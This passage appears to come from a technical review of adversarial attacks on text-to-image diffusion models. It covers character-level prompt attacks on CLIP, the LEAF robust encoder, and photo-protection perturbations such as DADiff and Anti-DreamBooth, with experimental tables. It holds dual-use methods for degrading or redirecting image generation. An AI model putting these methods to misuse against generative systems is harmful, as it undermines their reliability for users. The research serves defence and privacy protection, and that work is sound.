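Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the prompt with the added word and $\tau$ is CLIP's text encoder. "Query-free" means that the search runs only the text encoder and never generates an image, so it needs much less compute than SAGE.

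Zhuang and colleagues compared three ways to search. The first was 100 steps of a version of PGD that uses gradients to choose tokens. The second was a greedy search for the five characters that most reduce the similarity. The third was a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters candidate strings and selects the best, run for 50 generations of 20 candidates. For each of 20 prompts written by ChatGPT, they generated ten images on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used the CLIP score to measure how well the images matched the original prompt.

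| Added characters | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Random | 0.271 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 |
| PGD | 0.226 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

Random characters barely change the score, so the choice of characters matters much more than their presence. The genetic algorithm uses no gradients but did better than PGD, probably because changing one character can alter the encoding abruptly, and gradients predict such changes poorly.

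The attack can also target one part of a prompt. To remove "a young man", for example, Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences containing that phrase, encoded each sentence with and without it, and compared the encodings entry by entry. With their settings, an entry counts only if it changes in the same direction in all ten pairs. The search then minimises the similarity over only those entries. The score for the targeted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186, and much of the rest of the scene survived in the published examples.

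The attack on "A black bicycle against a brick wall" added an E, a dollar sign, a 9 and two punctuation marks, and the images resembled the film robot WALL-E. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that the model had joined "wall" to the E, but the other four characters contributed most of the effect. The full string lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, while adding only "E" gave 0.297 and adding "WALLE" gave 0.291.

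### Changing characters inside the prompt

*CAHS-Attack* minimises the same similarity without gradients, but it can also alter the words already in the prompt. Its first stage is a genetic algorithm that keeps exactly three characters altered. A mutation either tries another character at an altered position, or restores one position and alters a different one. The best prompts then go to a tree search, which adds three more characters at the end. Each branch of the tree is a partial suffix. The search completes each one at random several times, scores the results and keeps the best score, because an average could hide a single very damaging suffix.

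The paper calls this a black-box attack because it uses no gradients, but every score requires the output of CLIP's text encoder. A service with a private encoder would not provide that output.

The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two prompts for each of 1,000 object classes, a short one of the form "A photo of [object]" and a long one written by ChatGPT. Each evaluation covered 50,000 images.

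| Attack | CLIP score, short prompts | CLIP score, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Query-free attack, genetic search | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| Three characters added by tree search | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| Three characters altered by genetic search | 0.163 | 0.256 |
| Three altered, then "###" added | 0.160 | 0.257 |
| Full CAHS-Attack | 0.149 | 0.253 |

Nearly all the reduction comes from altering characters inside the prompt. When the method may only add characters, it does about as well as the query-free attack. In the paper's example, the altered prompt contains "bic)cle". A person can still read this, but the edit removes the one word that names the object, which the query-free attack leaves intact. The large difference in the table therefore comes more from which edits each attack may make than from the quality of the tree search.

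Long prompts are harder to attack because they describe the object in several ways, and three characters can damage only a few words. Added characters alone had no measurable effect on how well the images matched the long prompts.

The paper also counts low similarity between the old and new prompts as success. On short prompts, CAHS-Attack lowered the similarity to 0.185. The lowest score among earlier methods was 0.522, from the attack by Du and colleagues, even though that attack penalises changes of meaning.

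### Training a steadier text encoder

If small typing changes move the encoder's output too far, one answer is to retrain the encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do this with a method they call LEAF, which extends an earlier defence for CLIP's image encoder to text. It trains a new encoder $f_\theta$ to give an altered caption the encoding that the original CLIP gives the clean one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{S'_i}\; \lVert f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S'_i)\rVert_2^2$$

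$S_i$ is a caption, and $S'_i$ is the most damaging version that can be made by inserting, deleting or replacing up to a set number of characters. The new encoder stays close to the old one on clean text, so Stable Diffusion can use it without retraining the denoising network.

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long at every training step, so LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position where the error is largest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that gives the largest error. In a test on a smaller CLIP model, this took about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough attack. The encoders trained with the two attacks were almost equally robust. The main training used one character change per caption and ran for 30 passes over 80,000 captions.

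Changing one letter can turn "bear" into "beer", and an encoder trained to treat the two words alike would work less well. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore also use a standard word list to reject changes that create new English words. A few get past this check, such as "smurf" for "surf".

To test the encoders, they attacked captions from the MS-COCO image collection. They again minimised the similarity between the clean and altered encodings, and they computed the attack separately for each encoder so that the robust one was tested on strings made to attack it. A different CLIP model scored how well the image matched the original caption, here on a scale 100 times larger than in the tables above.

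| Characters changed | v1.5, standard encoder | v1.5, robust encoder | SDXL, standard encoders | SDXL, robust encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

With two changed characters, the standard version of v1.5 loses 8.54 points. The robust encoder recovers 2.27 of them, or about 27%, and it recovers about 34% of the loss for SDXL. With one changed character, it recovers 11% for v1.5 and 29% for SDXL. On captions from Flickr30k, another image collection, the robust encoder does slightly worse than the standard one on v1.5 with one changed character (30.37 against 30.72), but better with two.

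The encodings improve far more than the pictures. On v1.5 with two changes, the similarity between clean and altered encodings rises from 0.33 to 0.73. The pictures may improve less because training compares only the summary vector of each caption. The denoising network receives the row for a misspelled "bicycle", which could still be wrong even when the summary vector is nearly right.

The robust encoder also made it easier to recover text from its encodings, raising the share of recovered words from 34.4% to 46.4%.

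These tests make at most four changes to a prompt, fewer than the query-free attack or CAHS-Attack makes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also exclude attacks that replace or add whole words, because such edits often change what a prompt means. Neither the training nor the tests therefore cover SAGE's readable prompts.

### Why it does not stop a replaced vector

A robust encoder limits how far a typed prompt can move the conditioning vector, but an attacker who replaces that vector bypasses the encoder. The denoising error depends on the noisy image, the timestep, the vector and the denoising network's weights, and LEAF changes none of these. If an adversarial vector ruined images on v1.5 before the encoder was swapped, the network will process the same 59,136 numbers with the same weights afterwards. Only the encoding of the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance also uses, would change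 slightly.

A learned token embedding is an intermediate case because it passes through the encoder like any other token, so a robust encoder might weaken its effect somewhat. But LEAF trains only on altered text, so all the token embeddings used in training come from the dictionary, and an optimised embedding can lie far from any of them.

A defence against replaced vectors would have to change the denoising network, perhaps by training it on altered vectors. Someone protecting photographs does not need to defeat this defence, because they run the attack on their own copy of the model and can leave the defence out.

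## Combining the text-level and image-level attacks

Someone who wants to stop strangers from customising a model with their photographs has to alter the photographs before posting them. A stranger then chooses the model, the keyword that stands for the person, the caption for the training pictures and the prompts for new images. Tang and colleagues compute the alteration using an adversarial prompt vector, hoping that it will still work if the stranger makes choices the person did not foresee.

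### The protection task

Le and colleagues set out this task in the Anti-DreamBooth paper as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{A}(\theta^*, X)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_{\mathrm{DB}}\big(\theta,\;x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)}\big),\qquad \lVert\delta^{(i)}\rVert\le\omega$$

$X$ is the set of clean photographs, which the owner keeps private, and $\delta^{(i)}$ is the perturbation of the $i$-th photograph. $L_{\mathrm{DB}}$ is the DreamBooth training loss, and $\mathcal{A}$ scores the customised model's pictures for quality and likeness. The weights $\theta^*$ depend on $\delta$ because the stranger trains on the perturbed photographs. Every change to the photographs therefore also changes the model under attack, whereas an attack on an image classifier has a fixed target.

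Solving this directly would require a complete DreamBooth run for every trial perturbation, and no single formula for $\mathcal{A}$ covers all the ways a picture can fail. Protection methods therefore usually raise the denoising error on a surrogate model instead. This is meant to make DreamBooth, which lowers the error on whatever photographs it receives, associate the keyword with distortions rather than a clean likeness.

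Le and colleagues call the setting "convenient" if the protector knows the model, keyword and training caption, and "adverse" if any of them is unknown. They consider the convenient setting realistic because people tend to keep the defaults in DreamBooth's code and because, in 2023, Stable Diffusion was the only high-quality open model. The second reason is weaker now that other open models, such as FLUX.1-dev, have been released.

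Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Diffusion*, tested how much a wrong guess about the prompt weakens Anti-DreamBooth. They computed its perturbations with one of two prompts, tested the customised models with both, and counted the images in which a detector found no face.

| Prompt used to compute the perturbation | Tested with "a photo of sks person" | Tested with "a dslr portrait of sks person" |
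|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | 60% | 37% |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 48% | 40% |

Guessing the prompt correctly gains the protector 12 percentage points on the photo prompt but only 3 on the portrait prompt. Most of the fall from 60% to 37% therefore occurs because the portrait prompt is harder to disrupt, whichever prompt the protector used. A method that does well on unfamiliar prompts may be more disruptive overall and no less dependent on guessing the prompt.

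### Earlier methods that change only the image

AdvDM (2023) uses PGD to raise the denoising error of a fixed model, mainly to keep Textual Inversion from imitating artists. Anti-DreamBooth (2023) also fine-tunes the surrogate between rounds of PGD, so that it computes the perturbation against a model more like the one someone else will train on the images. SimAC (2024) uses a greedy search to find the timesteps with the largest gradients and accounts for the frequency content of images. DisDiff, from *Disrupting Diffusion* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024), suppresses cross-attention to the keyword and takes larger PGD steps at timesteps where the gradient is strong and concentrated.

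None of these methods optimises the text. Tang and colleagues' DADiff keeps PGD and the alternating training, and adds a target computed with the adversarial vector.

### Copying the vector's effect into the photograph

In DADiff's second stage only the pixels change. The adversarial prompt vector, $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, which the first stage optimised to raise the denoising error, stays fixed. Let $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ be the ordinary conditioning vector for "a photo of sks person", and let $f_c$ be the output of the $c$-th cross-attention layer. The cross-attention loss is

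$$L_{CA}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\cos\Big(f_c(x_0+\delta,\;p_{\mathrm{new}}),\;f_c(x_0,\;p_{\mathrm{adv}})\Big)$$

The attack maximises this sum. The first output comes from the perturbed photograph with the ordinary prompt, which a stranger's training run will use. The second comes from the clean photograph with the adversarial vector, a combination chosen to make the network estimate noise badly. If the two outputs become similar, the perturbed photograph alone should produce some of the internal signals that otherwise require the adversarial vector.

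An exact match is rarely possible, because changing the pixels alters only the attention weights and not the value rows that the layer averages, which come from the prompt.

Suppose the ordinary prompt has two tokens with value rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Every output then has the form $(a, 1-a)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. If the adversarial vector's output is $(-1, 0.5)$, the closest direction available is $(0,1)$, and the cosine similarity is about 0.45. No perturbation can do better in this example. The loss therefore pulls the outputs towards those of the adversarial vector but cannot reproduce its whole effect. (A real layer has many more tokens and several sets of weights, which leaves more room, but the same restriction applies to each set.)

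Tang and colleagues say in their overview that both outputs come from perturbed photographs, but their formula uses the clean photograph for the target. If the perturbed photograph were used for both outputs, a perturbation could score perfectly by making the layers' output independent of the text, since both text vectors would then give the same result. The formula prevents this because its target doesn't depend on $\delta$. They also call the measure a cosine similarity "distance", but the attack has to raise the similarity, and maximising a distance would push the outputs apart.

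DisDiff also attacks cross-attention, but through the attention weights of a single token. Liu and colleagues observed that ordinary DreamBooth training makes "sks" attend to the face, while "person" becomes less prominent. They define $E$ as the keyword's share of the squared attention weights of all tokens, and maximise $(1-E)^2$, which lowers that share without specifying where the attention should go instead. DADiff compares entire layer outputs, so it specifies a result and doesn't single out the keyword, although the ordinary prompt still contains it.

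### Self-attention and the denoising error

Self-attention layers use the same formula as cross-attention, but compute the queries, keys and values all from the image features. They let one part of a picture influence another, which helps a network draw two matching eyes, for example. DADiff tries to disrupt these relations by maximising the mean squared error (MSE) between the layers' outputs for the perturbed and clean photographs:

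$$L_{SA}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(f_s(x_0+\delta),\;f_s(x_0)\Big)$$

Self-attention does not take the prompt as input, but the features reaching later layers have already passed through cross-attention. Tang and colleagues therefore use the ordinary prompt for both photographs, at the same timestep. When $\delta$ is zero, the two outputs are equal and the gradient of this loss is zero, so the other losses or a random starting perturbation must provide the first step.

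A single weight combines the two attention losses:

$$L_A=\alpha_1 L_{CA}+(1-\alpha_1)L_{SA}$$

The pseudocode swaps the weights, giving $\alpha_1$ to self-attention and $1-\alpha_1$ to cross-attention. Tang and colleagues set $\alpha_1=0.5$, so both versions give the same result, but anyone using another value has to choose which version to follow.

DADiff weights the two losses equally, but this does not give them equal influence. It uses every attention layer in the upsampling half of the U-Net, which in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has nine cross-attention and nine self-attention layers. Cosine similarity is at most 1, so $L_{CA}$ cannot exceed 9, while the squared differences in $L_{SA}$ have no fixed upper limit. If the self-attention gradient is much larger than the cross-attention gradient, it will largely determine the gradient of $L_A$, and the adversarial vector will have little effect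 on the photograph. Normalising each gradient separately would prevent this, but DADiff normalises only their combination.

The main objective remains the denoising error of the perturbed photograph with the ordinary prompt:

$$L_{\mathrm{cond}}=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,p_{\mathrm{new}})\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_t$ is now the noised version of $x_0+\delta$.

### One update of the pixels

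Tang and colleagues found that the attention losses had much larger gradients than the denoising error. They therefore scale the two gradients separately before adding them:

$$g^r=\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla_\delta L_{\mathrm{cond}}^{(b)}}{\big\lVert\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla_\delta L_{\mathrm{cond}}^{(b)}\big\rVert_1}+\alpha_2\,\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla_\delta L_A^{(b)}}{\big\lVert\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla_\delta L_A^{(b)}\big\rVert_1}$$

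$$\delta^{r+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\omega\big(\delta^r+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^r)\big)$$

The superscript $(b)$ marks a loss computed at one of $B=25$ timesteps, and $\alpha_2$ is 0.4. The last line is ordinary PGD. Three invented pixel values show what the scaling does:

| Pixel value | Gradient of the denoising error | Gradient of the attention loss | First gradient, scaled | Second gradient, scaled, times 0.4 | Sum | Change in pixel value |
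|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 | +0.005 |
| B | −0.001 | 8 | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | +0.005 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.21 | +0.005 |

Without scaling, the attention loss would determine all three directions, and C would go down. With scaling, it determines only B's direction, because most of its gradient is concentrated there. Since the attention loss has a weight of 0.4, its scaled gradient at a pixel value must be more than 2.5 times as large as that of the denoising error to outweigh it.

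PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the L1 norm makes no difference here, though it would greatly change the step size in the text stage.

### Twenty-five timesteps at once

Earlier methods compute each PGD step at a single timestep. DADiff divides the 1,000 timesteps into 25 consecutive segments of 40, draws one timestep at random from each, and adds up the gradients, so each update covers the whole range.

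Drawing 25 timesteps independently from the whole range would cover it less evenly. Each segment would have a 36% chance of receiving none, so about nine of the 25 would be empty in a typical update. Tang and colleagues plotted the losses during an attack and found that they fluctuated widely with a single timestep and rose steadily with the segments. They did not separate the effect of the segments from the effect of using 25 gradients instead of one, which would reduce the fluctuations by itself.

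Whereas the text stage normalises each timestep's gradient, the image stage adds the 25 gradients and then normalises the total, so timesteps with large gradients count for more. Tang and colleagues report that a score based on gradient size falls as the timestep rises, so the lightly noised photographs at low timesteps probably have the most influence.

That may help, because in the DisDiff experiments the keyword's attention moved towards the face as the timestep became smaller, and was often on irrelevant areas at large timesteps. DisDiff scores each timestep by the size of its gradient minus the gradient's entropy, or spread, over the image, with both rescaled to between 0 and 1. It then takes larger steps where the score is high. DADiff's sum favours some of the same timesteps without computing a score, and still includes the others.

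### Alternating with DreamBooth training

The perturbation has to work on a model that someone has fine-tuned, so DADiff repeatedly trains its own surrogate during the attack. One round runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune the surrogate on the clean photographs with DreamBooth.
2. Make six PGD updates to the perturbation, each using 25 timesteps.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate on the perturbed photographs.

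Fifty rounds give 300 PGD updates. The adversarial vector stays the same throughout, but the cross-attention target changes, because each round computes it with the surrogate's current weights.

Tang and colleagues say that they follow Anti-DreamBooth's alternating scheme, but their pseudocode differs from it. Anti-DreamBooth trains a temporary copy of the surrogate on a separate set of clean photographs and uses that copy to compute the perturbation. It trains the main surrogate only on perturbed photographs. DADiff's pseudocode trains the same surrogate in both steps and carries it forward, which is closer to the situation of a stranger who has a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures. The pseudocode may just have left out the temporary copy.

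The printed DreamBooth loss also reverses its two captions. It pairs the person's photographs with "a photo of person" and the generated pictures of other people with the caption that contains the keyword "sks". Training on that loss would teach the model that "sks" means people in general. An implementation of DADiff needs the captions swapped, as in Le and colleagues' version of the loss.

| Setting | Value |
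|---|---|
| Default surrogate | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Prompt | "A photo of sks person" |
| Photographs per person | 4 clean and 4 to protect |
| PGD updates | 50 × 6 = 300 |
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.005 |
| Limit $\omega$ on each colour value | 0.05 |
| Timesteps per update | 25 |
| Weights | $\alpha_1=0.5$, $\alpha_2=0.4$ |

The size of the 0.05 limit depends on the colour scale, which Tang and colleagues do not state. The limit equals about 13 of the usual 255 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1, and about 6 if it runs from −1 to 1, as it does inside Stable Diffusion's software. A limit of 6 seems more likely, because Zheng and colleagues applied the same limit to five protection methods, and the image-quality scores they report for customisation correspond to a typical change of about 4 to 5 levels. That is high but possible for a limit of 6, and rather low for 13.

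**The protector posts only the perturbed photographs.** The adversarial vector stays on the protector's computer, so it can add to the protection only through the pixel changes, which are at most 0.05.

### What each stage costs

Measured in timestep evaluations, the text stage adds only about 7% to the work of the image stage, 500 against 7,500.

An image-stage evaluation also takes more computation. The network processes the perturbed photograph with the ordinary prompt, the clean photograph with the ordinary prompt, and the clean photograph with the adversarial vector. Each of the two separately scaled gradients then needs its own backward pass. The following counts assume a straightforward implementation that processes a person's photographs as one batch.

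| | Text stage | Image stage |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 500 | 300 |
| Timestep evaluations | 500 | 7,500 |
| Forward passes | 500 | 22,500 |
| Backward passes | 500 | 15,000 |

The text stage adds less than 3% to the number of passes through the network. The percentage is even smaller when the DreamBooth training between PGD updates and the extra backpropagation through the image encoder are included.

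Making the vector takes 1,000 forward passes in the text stage. Using it takes another 7,500 in the image stage, because one of the three passes in every evaluation only computes the vector's target. Dropping the vector would save all 8,500 passes, or about 22% of the total in the table.

### Fitting the text to the photograph instead

Anti-Diffusion, the protection method of Zheng and colleagues, also optimises a conditioning vector before changing the pixels, but it does so to lower the denoising error rather than raise it. It starts from the empty prompt and searches for the vector that best describes the photograph. PGD then changes the pixels to raise the error under that vector.

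Zheng and colleagues do this because the protector cannot know what caption a stranger will write. If the perturbation raises the error even with the text that best suits the photograph, it should also raise it with a less suitable caption. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because PGD works on one vector at a time and the perturbation may depend on details of that vector. DADiff computes its denoising error with one fixed caption and uses the optimised vector only as a target for cross-attention. A method could combine the two approaches by replacing the fixed caption with a well-fitting vector and still taking its cross-attention target from an adversarial one.

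Anti-Diffusion's image stage has a second loss, which pushes the cross-attention map towards a matrix of zeros. The attention weights cannot all be zero, because the softmax makes them add up to 1 at every location. With 77 tokens, their sum of squares is smallest when each token has a weight of 1/77. Setting the scores before the softmax to zero gives the same weights. The loss therefore spreads attention evenly over all the tokens, so the image no longer responds to particular words.

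The method runs for five epochs, each with 30 text updates, 10 PGD updates and 20 updates of the denoising network. This takes about three minutes on an NVIDIA A6000. The text search resumes in every epoch, so the vector, unlike DADiff's, can adapt as the photograph and network change.

### Letting an image guide the text

Images can also help an attack that changes only the prompt. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes MMP-Attack, which appends four words to a prompt such as "a photo of car" to make the model draw a chosen object, such as a bird, instead of the car. The attack uses a reference picture of the bird, but does not alter the picture or give it to the diffusion model.

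Let $v$ be CLIP's encoding of the full prompt, $v_{\mathrm{image}}$ its encoding of the reference picture, and $v_{\mathrm{text}}$ its encoding of "a photo of bird". The attack chooses the suffix $s$ by solving

$$\max_{s}\;\cos(v,\,v_{\mathrm{image}})+\lambda\cos(v,\,v_{\mathrm{text}})$$

Like PEZ, it projects the embeddings onto real tokens at each iteration. It needs CLIP's weights but generates no images during the search.

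The combined attack adds a picture because prompts with similar text encodings can have different subjects. Yang and colleagues filled each of 100 sentence templates with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" and generated an image for each of the 400 prompts. In a two-dimensional plot, the text encodings of different subjects were mixed together, while the image encodings formed a cluster for each subject. A search that uses only text encodings may therefore match a sentence's wording but miss its subject.

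An object detector found the target but not the original object in 81.8% of the images on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 86.4% on v2.1. Appending random words succeeded in less than 1%. The attack seems to depend mostly on the image target, since results with $\lambda=0$, which removes the text target, were similar to those with a small positive $\lambda$. The success rate peaked at $\lambda=0.1$ and fell quickly at higher values. Some suffixes also named the target indirectly. The search excluded the 20 tokens closest to the target's name, but still found "buick" for a car and "terriers" for a dog.

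### Changing both at the same time

*Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion* (Du, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes TEOI, an attack that updates text and pixels together. Given an input picture and a target picture, TEOI searches for an editing instruction and a faint change to the input that make an image editor produce the target, even though the instruction doesn't describe it.

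The joint attack targets StyleCLIP, which edits images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN generates an image in one pass, so backpropagating from the finished image to both inputs takes little computation. The attack on Stable Diffusion changes only the text.

For a text embedding $e$, input image $x$, target image $x_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ and generator $G$, the joint loss is

$$L=\big(1-\cos(e,\,e_{\mathrm{tgt}})\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(e,x),\,x_{\mathrm{tgt}}\big)+\Big|\,\lVert e\rVert_1-\bar n\,\Big|$$

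where $e_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is CLIP's encoding of the target and $\bar n$ is the average L1 norm of real prompts' embeddings. Every iteration uses this one loss to update both inputs:

$$e\leftarrow e-\alpha\nabla_e L,\qquad x\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(x-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The second term makes the result look like the target. The third term keeps $e$ similar to embeddings that text can produce. All these embeddings have length 1, so their L1 norm measures how evenly the values are spread. The norm ranges from 1 for a vector with a single non-zero entry to $\sqrt d$ for one with $d$ equal entries. Du and colleagues found that the embeddings of real prompts have more near-zero values than random vectors of the same length.

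The first term has the wrong sign. Minimising it makes the instruction more similar to the target, but the attack is supposed to find an instruction that does not describe the target. An implementation should minimise $\cos(e, e_{\mathrm{tgt}})$ instead. The published formula for the second term also gives the generator the original input rather than the perturbed one. As written, the loss would not depend on the perturbation, so there would be no gradient for updating the pixels.

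After the optimisation, a separate network turns $e$ back into words. Training that network took about two weeks on an NVIDIA A800, far longer than the protection methods need for a set of photographs.

Du and colleagues report a higher success rate for the joint attack than for the text-only one and credit the pixel changes. An attack counted as successful if at least one of four generated images resembled the target closely enough. The joint attack averaged 83% success when editing faces with StyleCLIP, while the text-only attack averaged 77.2% on everyday photographs with Stable Diffusion. Because the models and images differed, the pixel changes may not explain any of the difference in success. A fair test would run StyleCLIP with and without them.

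Optimising the vector and the pixels together also suits TEOI's purpose better than it suits protection. A TEOI attacker supplies both the instruction and the picture, so each can depend on the other. If a protector raised the denoising error this way, the perturbation might work only with the optimised vector, which a stranger would not use. DADiff avoids this by computing the perturbed photograph's denoising error with an ordinary prompt.

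| Method | Role of the text | Role of the image | Order of optimisation | What the attacker or protector supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DADiff | A vector that raises the error provides a target | Pixels change | Text once, then image | Photograph |
| Anti-Diffusion | A vector that lowers the error describes the photograph | Pixels change | Text and image in turn, five times | Photograph |
| MMP-Attack | Four added words change | A fixed picture provides a target | Text only | Prompt |
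| TEOI, joint version | An embedding changes | Pixels change | Both in every iteration | Instruction and photograph |

### Competing claims to be first

MMA-Diffusion, published in 2024, attacked text-to-image models through both prompts and images before DADiff did, and Du and colleagues list it among the first to do so. Tang and colleagues say that DADiff combines prompt-level and image-level attacks "for the first time", but the claim is hard to defend when stated so broadly. They cite MMA-Diffusion only for its attack on text.

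The abstract makes the narrower claim that DADiff is the first method to use a prompt-level attack in generating image-level adversarial examples. Anti-Diffusion, which apparently appeared slightly earlier in the same month, March 2025, comes closest to contradicting this claim, because it also optimises a conditioning vector before perturbing photographs. But it optimises the vector to describe the photograph well, so its text stage is not an attack. DADiff may well be the first method to protect photographs with an adversarial vector, though it was not the first to optimise text for that purpose.

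Du and colleagues' claim, published in November 2025, is about optimising the attacks on both inputs simultaneously. They say earlier attacks on both inputs treated them separately or in turn. This is also true of DADiff, so the two claims don't conflict. Du and colleagues' experiments support their claim only for a GAN-based editor. Yang and colleagues claim to be the first to visualise a diffusion model's text and image features together and observe how they differ. Their claim is about analysis, so it doesn't conflict with the other two.

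## What the combined attack achieves in tests

Tang and colleagues tested DADiff on photographs of 32 people, 16 each from the public face collections VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. They took eight photographs of each person, cropped and resized them to 512 × 512 pixels, and perturbed four of them, leaving the other four clean. Then, as a stranger would, they trained Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth for 1,000 steps, in batches of two images, and generated new pictures of the person. For comparison, they repeated this with perturbations from four earlier methods: AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and DisDiff.

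### Known and unseen prompts

The protector computes the perturbation with the prompt "a photo of sks person". In the main test, the stranger uses that same prompt to train the model and generate pictures. In a harder test, the stranger trains with that prompt but generates pictures with "a dslr portrait of sks person". Both tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each cell below gives the face detection failure rate (FDFR, the share of pictures in which a detector finds no face), with the identity score (ISM, the similarity between the faces it does find and the real person) in brackets.

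| Protection | VGGFace2, known prompt | VGGFace2, portrait prompt | CelebA-HQ, known prompt | CelebA-HQ, portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 (0.72) | 0.00 (0.53) | 0.00 (0.77) | 0.07 (0.49) |
| AdvDM | 0.33 (0.17) | 0.00 (0.23) | 0.67 (0.06) | 0.10 (0.06) |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.78 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.22) | 0.77 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.12) |
| SimAC | 0.72 (0.15) | 0.22 (0.38) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.47 (0.16) |
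| DisDiff | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.30) | 0.98 (0.03) | 0.56 (0.12) |
| DADiff | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.91 (0.04) | 0.98 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.03) |

With the known prompt, DADiff and DisDiff perform almost equally. A difference of 0.02 means little with 16 people per collection, and Tang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between people or repeated runs. With the portrait prompt, DADiff beats the best earlier method by 69 percentage points on VGGFace2 and 32 on CelebA-HQ, gaps far too large to be explained by the choice of people.

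DADiff's lead on CelebA-HQ looks smaller when judged by identity scores. With AdvDM's protection, the detector still found a face in 90% of the portraits, but those faces scored only 0.06 for likeness. The score was 0.49 without protection and 0.03 with DADiff. The faces under AdvDM also had a fairly high quality score (SER-FIQ) of 0.68. AdvDM therefore seems to have made the model draw clear faces of somebody else, which also protects against impersonation. On VGGFace2, DADiff is well ahead on both measures, and no earlier method brought the likeness below 0.22.

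Anti-DreamBooth also does unusually badly here with the portrait prompt. Using the same perturbation limit, Zheng and colleagues measured an FDFR of 0.37 for Anti-DreamBooth with these two prompts, while Tang and colleagues measured 0.10 and 0.17. The two groups may have used different people or training settings. DADiff would still be far ahead of Anti-DreamBooth if the latter scored 0.37.

Tang and colleagues tried three more unseen prompts, which put the person in front of a mirror, on a chair or by the Eiffel Tower. DADiff's FDFR was between 0.88 and 1.00 on all of them. On VGGFace2, DADiff beat the best earlier method by 19 to 50 percentage points. On CelebA-HQ, DisDiff already reached 1.00 with the mirror prompt and 0.99 with the chair prompt, so there was almost no room for improvement on those two.

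The published averages do not agree with these individual results. An appendix gives the average over all five prompts and both collections, and the ablations use the same average. Averaging the individual scores gives different numbers:

| Protection | Average FDFR as published | Average of the individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| SimAC | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| DisDiff | 0.62 | 0.70 |
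| DADiff | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Every published average is too low, and SimAC's is less than half what it should be. Separate runs with different random seeds might explain some of the discrepancy. If so, a method's average can vary by 0.1 or more between runs, and small differences elsewhere in the paper deserve little weight. DADiff ranks first on either set of numbers.

### A different keyword or training method

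The portrait test changes only the prompt the stranger uses after training, but a stranger may also pick another keyword for the person or train the model differently. To test these cases, Tang and colleagues computed perturbations with "sks" and DreamBooth as before, then trained with the keyword "asdf", with LoRA, or with Textual Inversion.

| What the stranger does differently | DADiff, FDFR | Best earlier method, FDFR | DADiff, ISM | No protection, ISM |
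|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword "asdf", photo prompt | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.02 | not reported |
| Keyword "asdf", portrait prompt | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | not reported |
| LoRA | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Changing either the keyword or the prompt weakens the protection slightly, but changing both weakens it greatly. Averaged over both collections, DADiff's FDFR is about 0.99 when the stranger does what the protector expected. It falls to 0.91 with a new keyword, 0.90 with the portrait prompt, and 0.25 with both. Tang and colleagues suggest that disturbing self-attention, which doesn't read the prompt, makes the perturbation less dependent on particular words. That might explain why the photo prompt still fails with the new keyword, but not why FDFR drops so sharply when the new keyword is used with the portrait prompt. They also didn't vary the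 rest of the training caption, so the effect of a caption such as "my friend asdf at the beach" is unknown.

Even at 0.25, most of the likeness is gone. The detected faces scored 0.09 for identity, compared with about 0.5 for unprotected portraits with the original keyword. Their image quality was also poor, with a SER-FIQ score of 0.14, while every earlier method scored 0.60 or more.

Under Textual Inversion, the detector finds a face in 62% of the pictures, but the identity score is only 0.05, so the faces hardly resemble the person. Textual Inversion gives a weak likeness even without protection (0.38), so the perturbation had less likeness to remove. LoRA is more worrying because the detector finds a face in 69% of the pictures and the identity score is 0.29, half the unprotected value, so a fair number of the pictures may still be recognisable. In the published LoRA examples, the person's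 identity is lost with the chair and Eiffel Tower prompts, which differ most from the training caption. Tang and colleagues describe the effect on other training methods as not strong enough.

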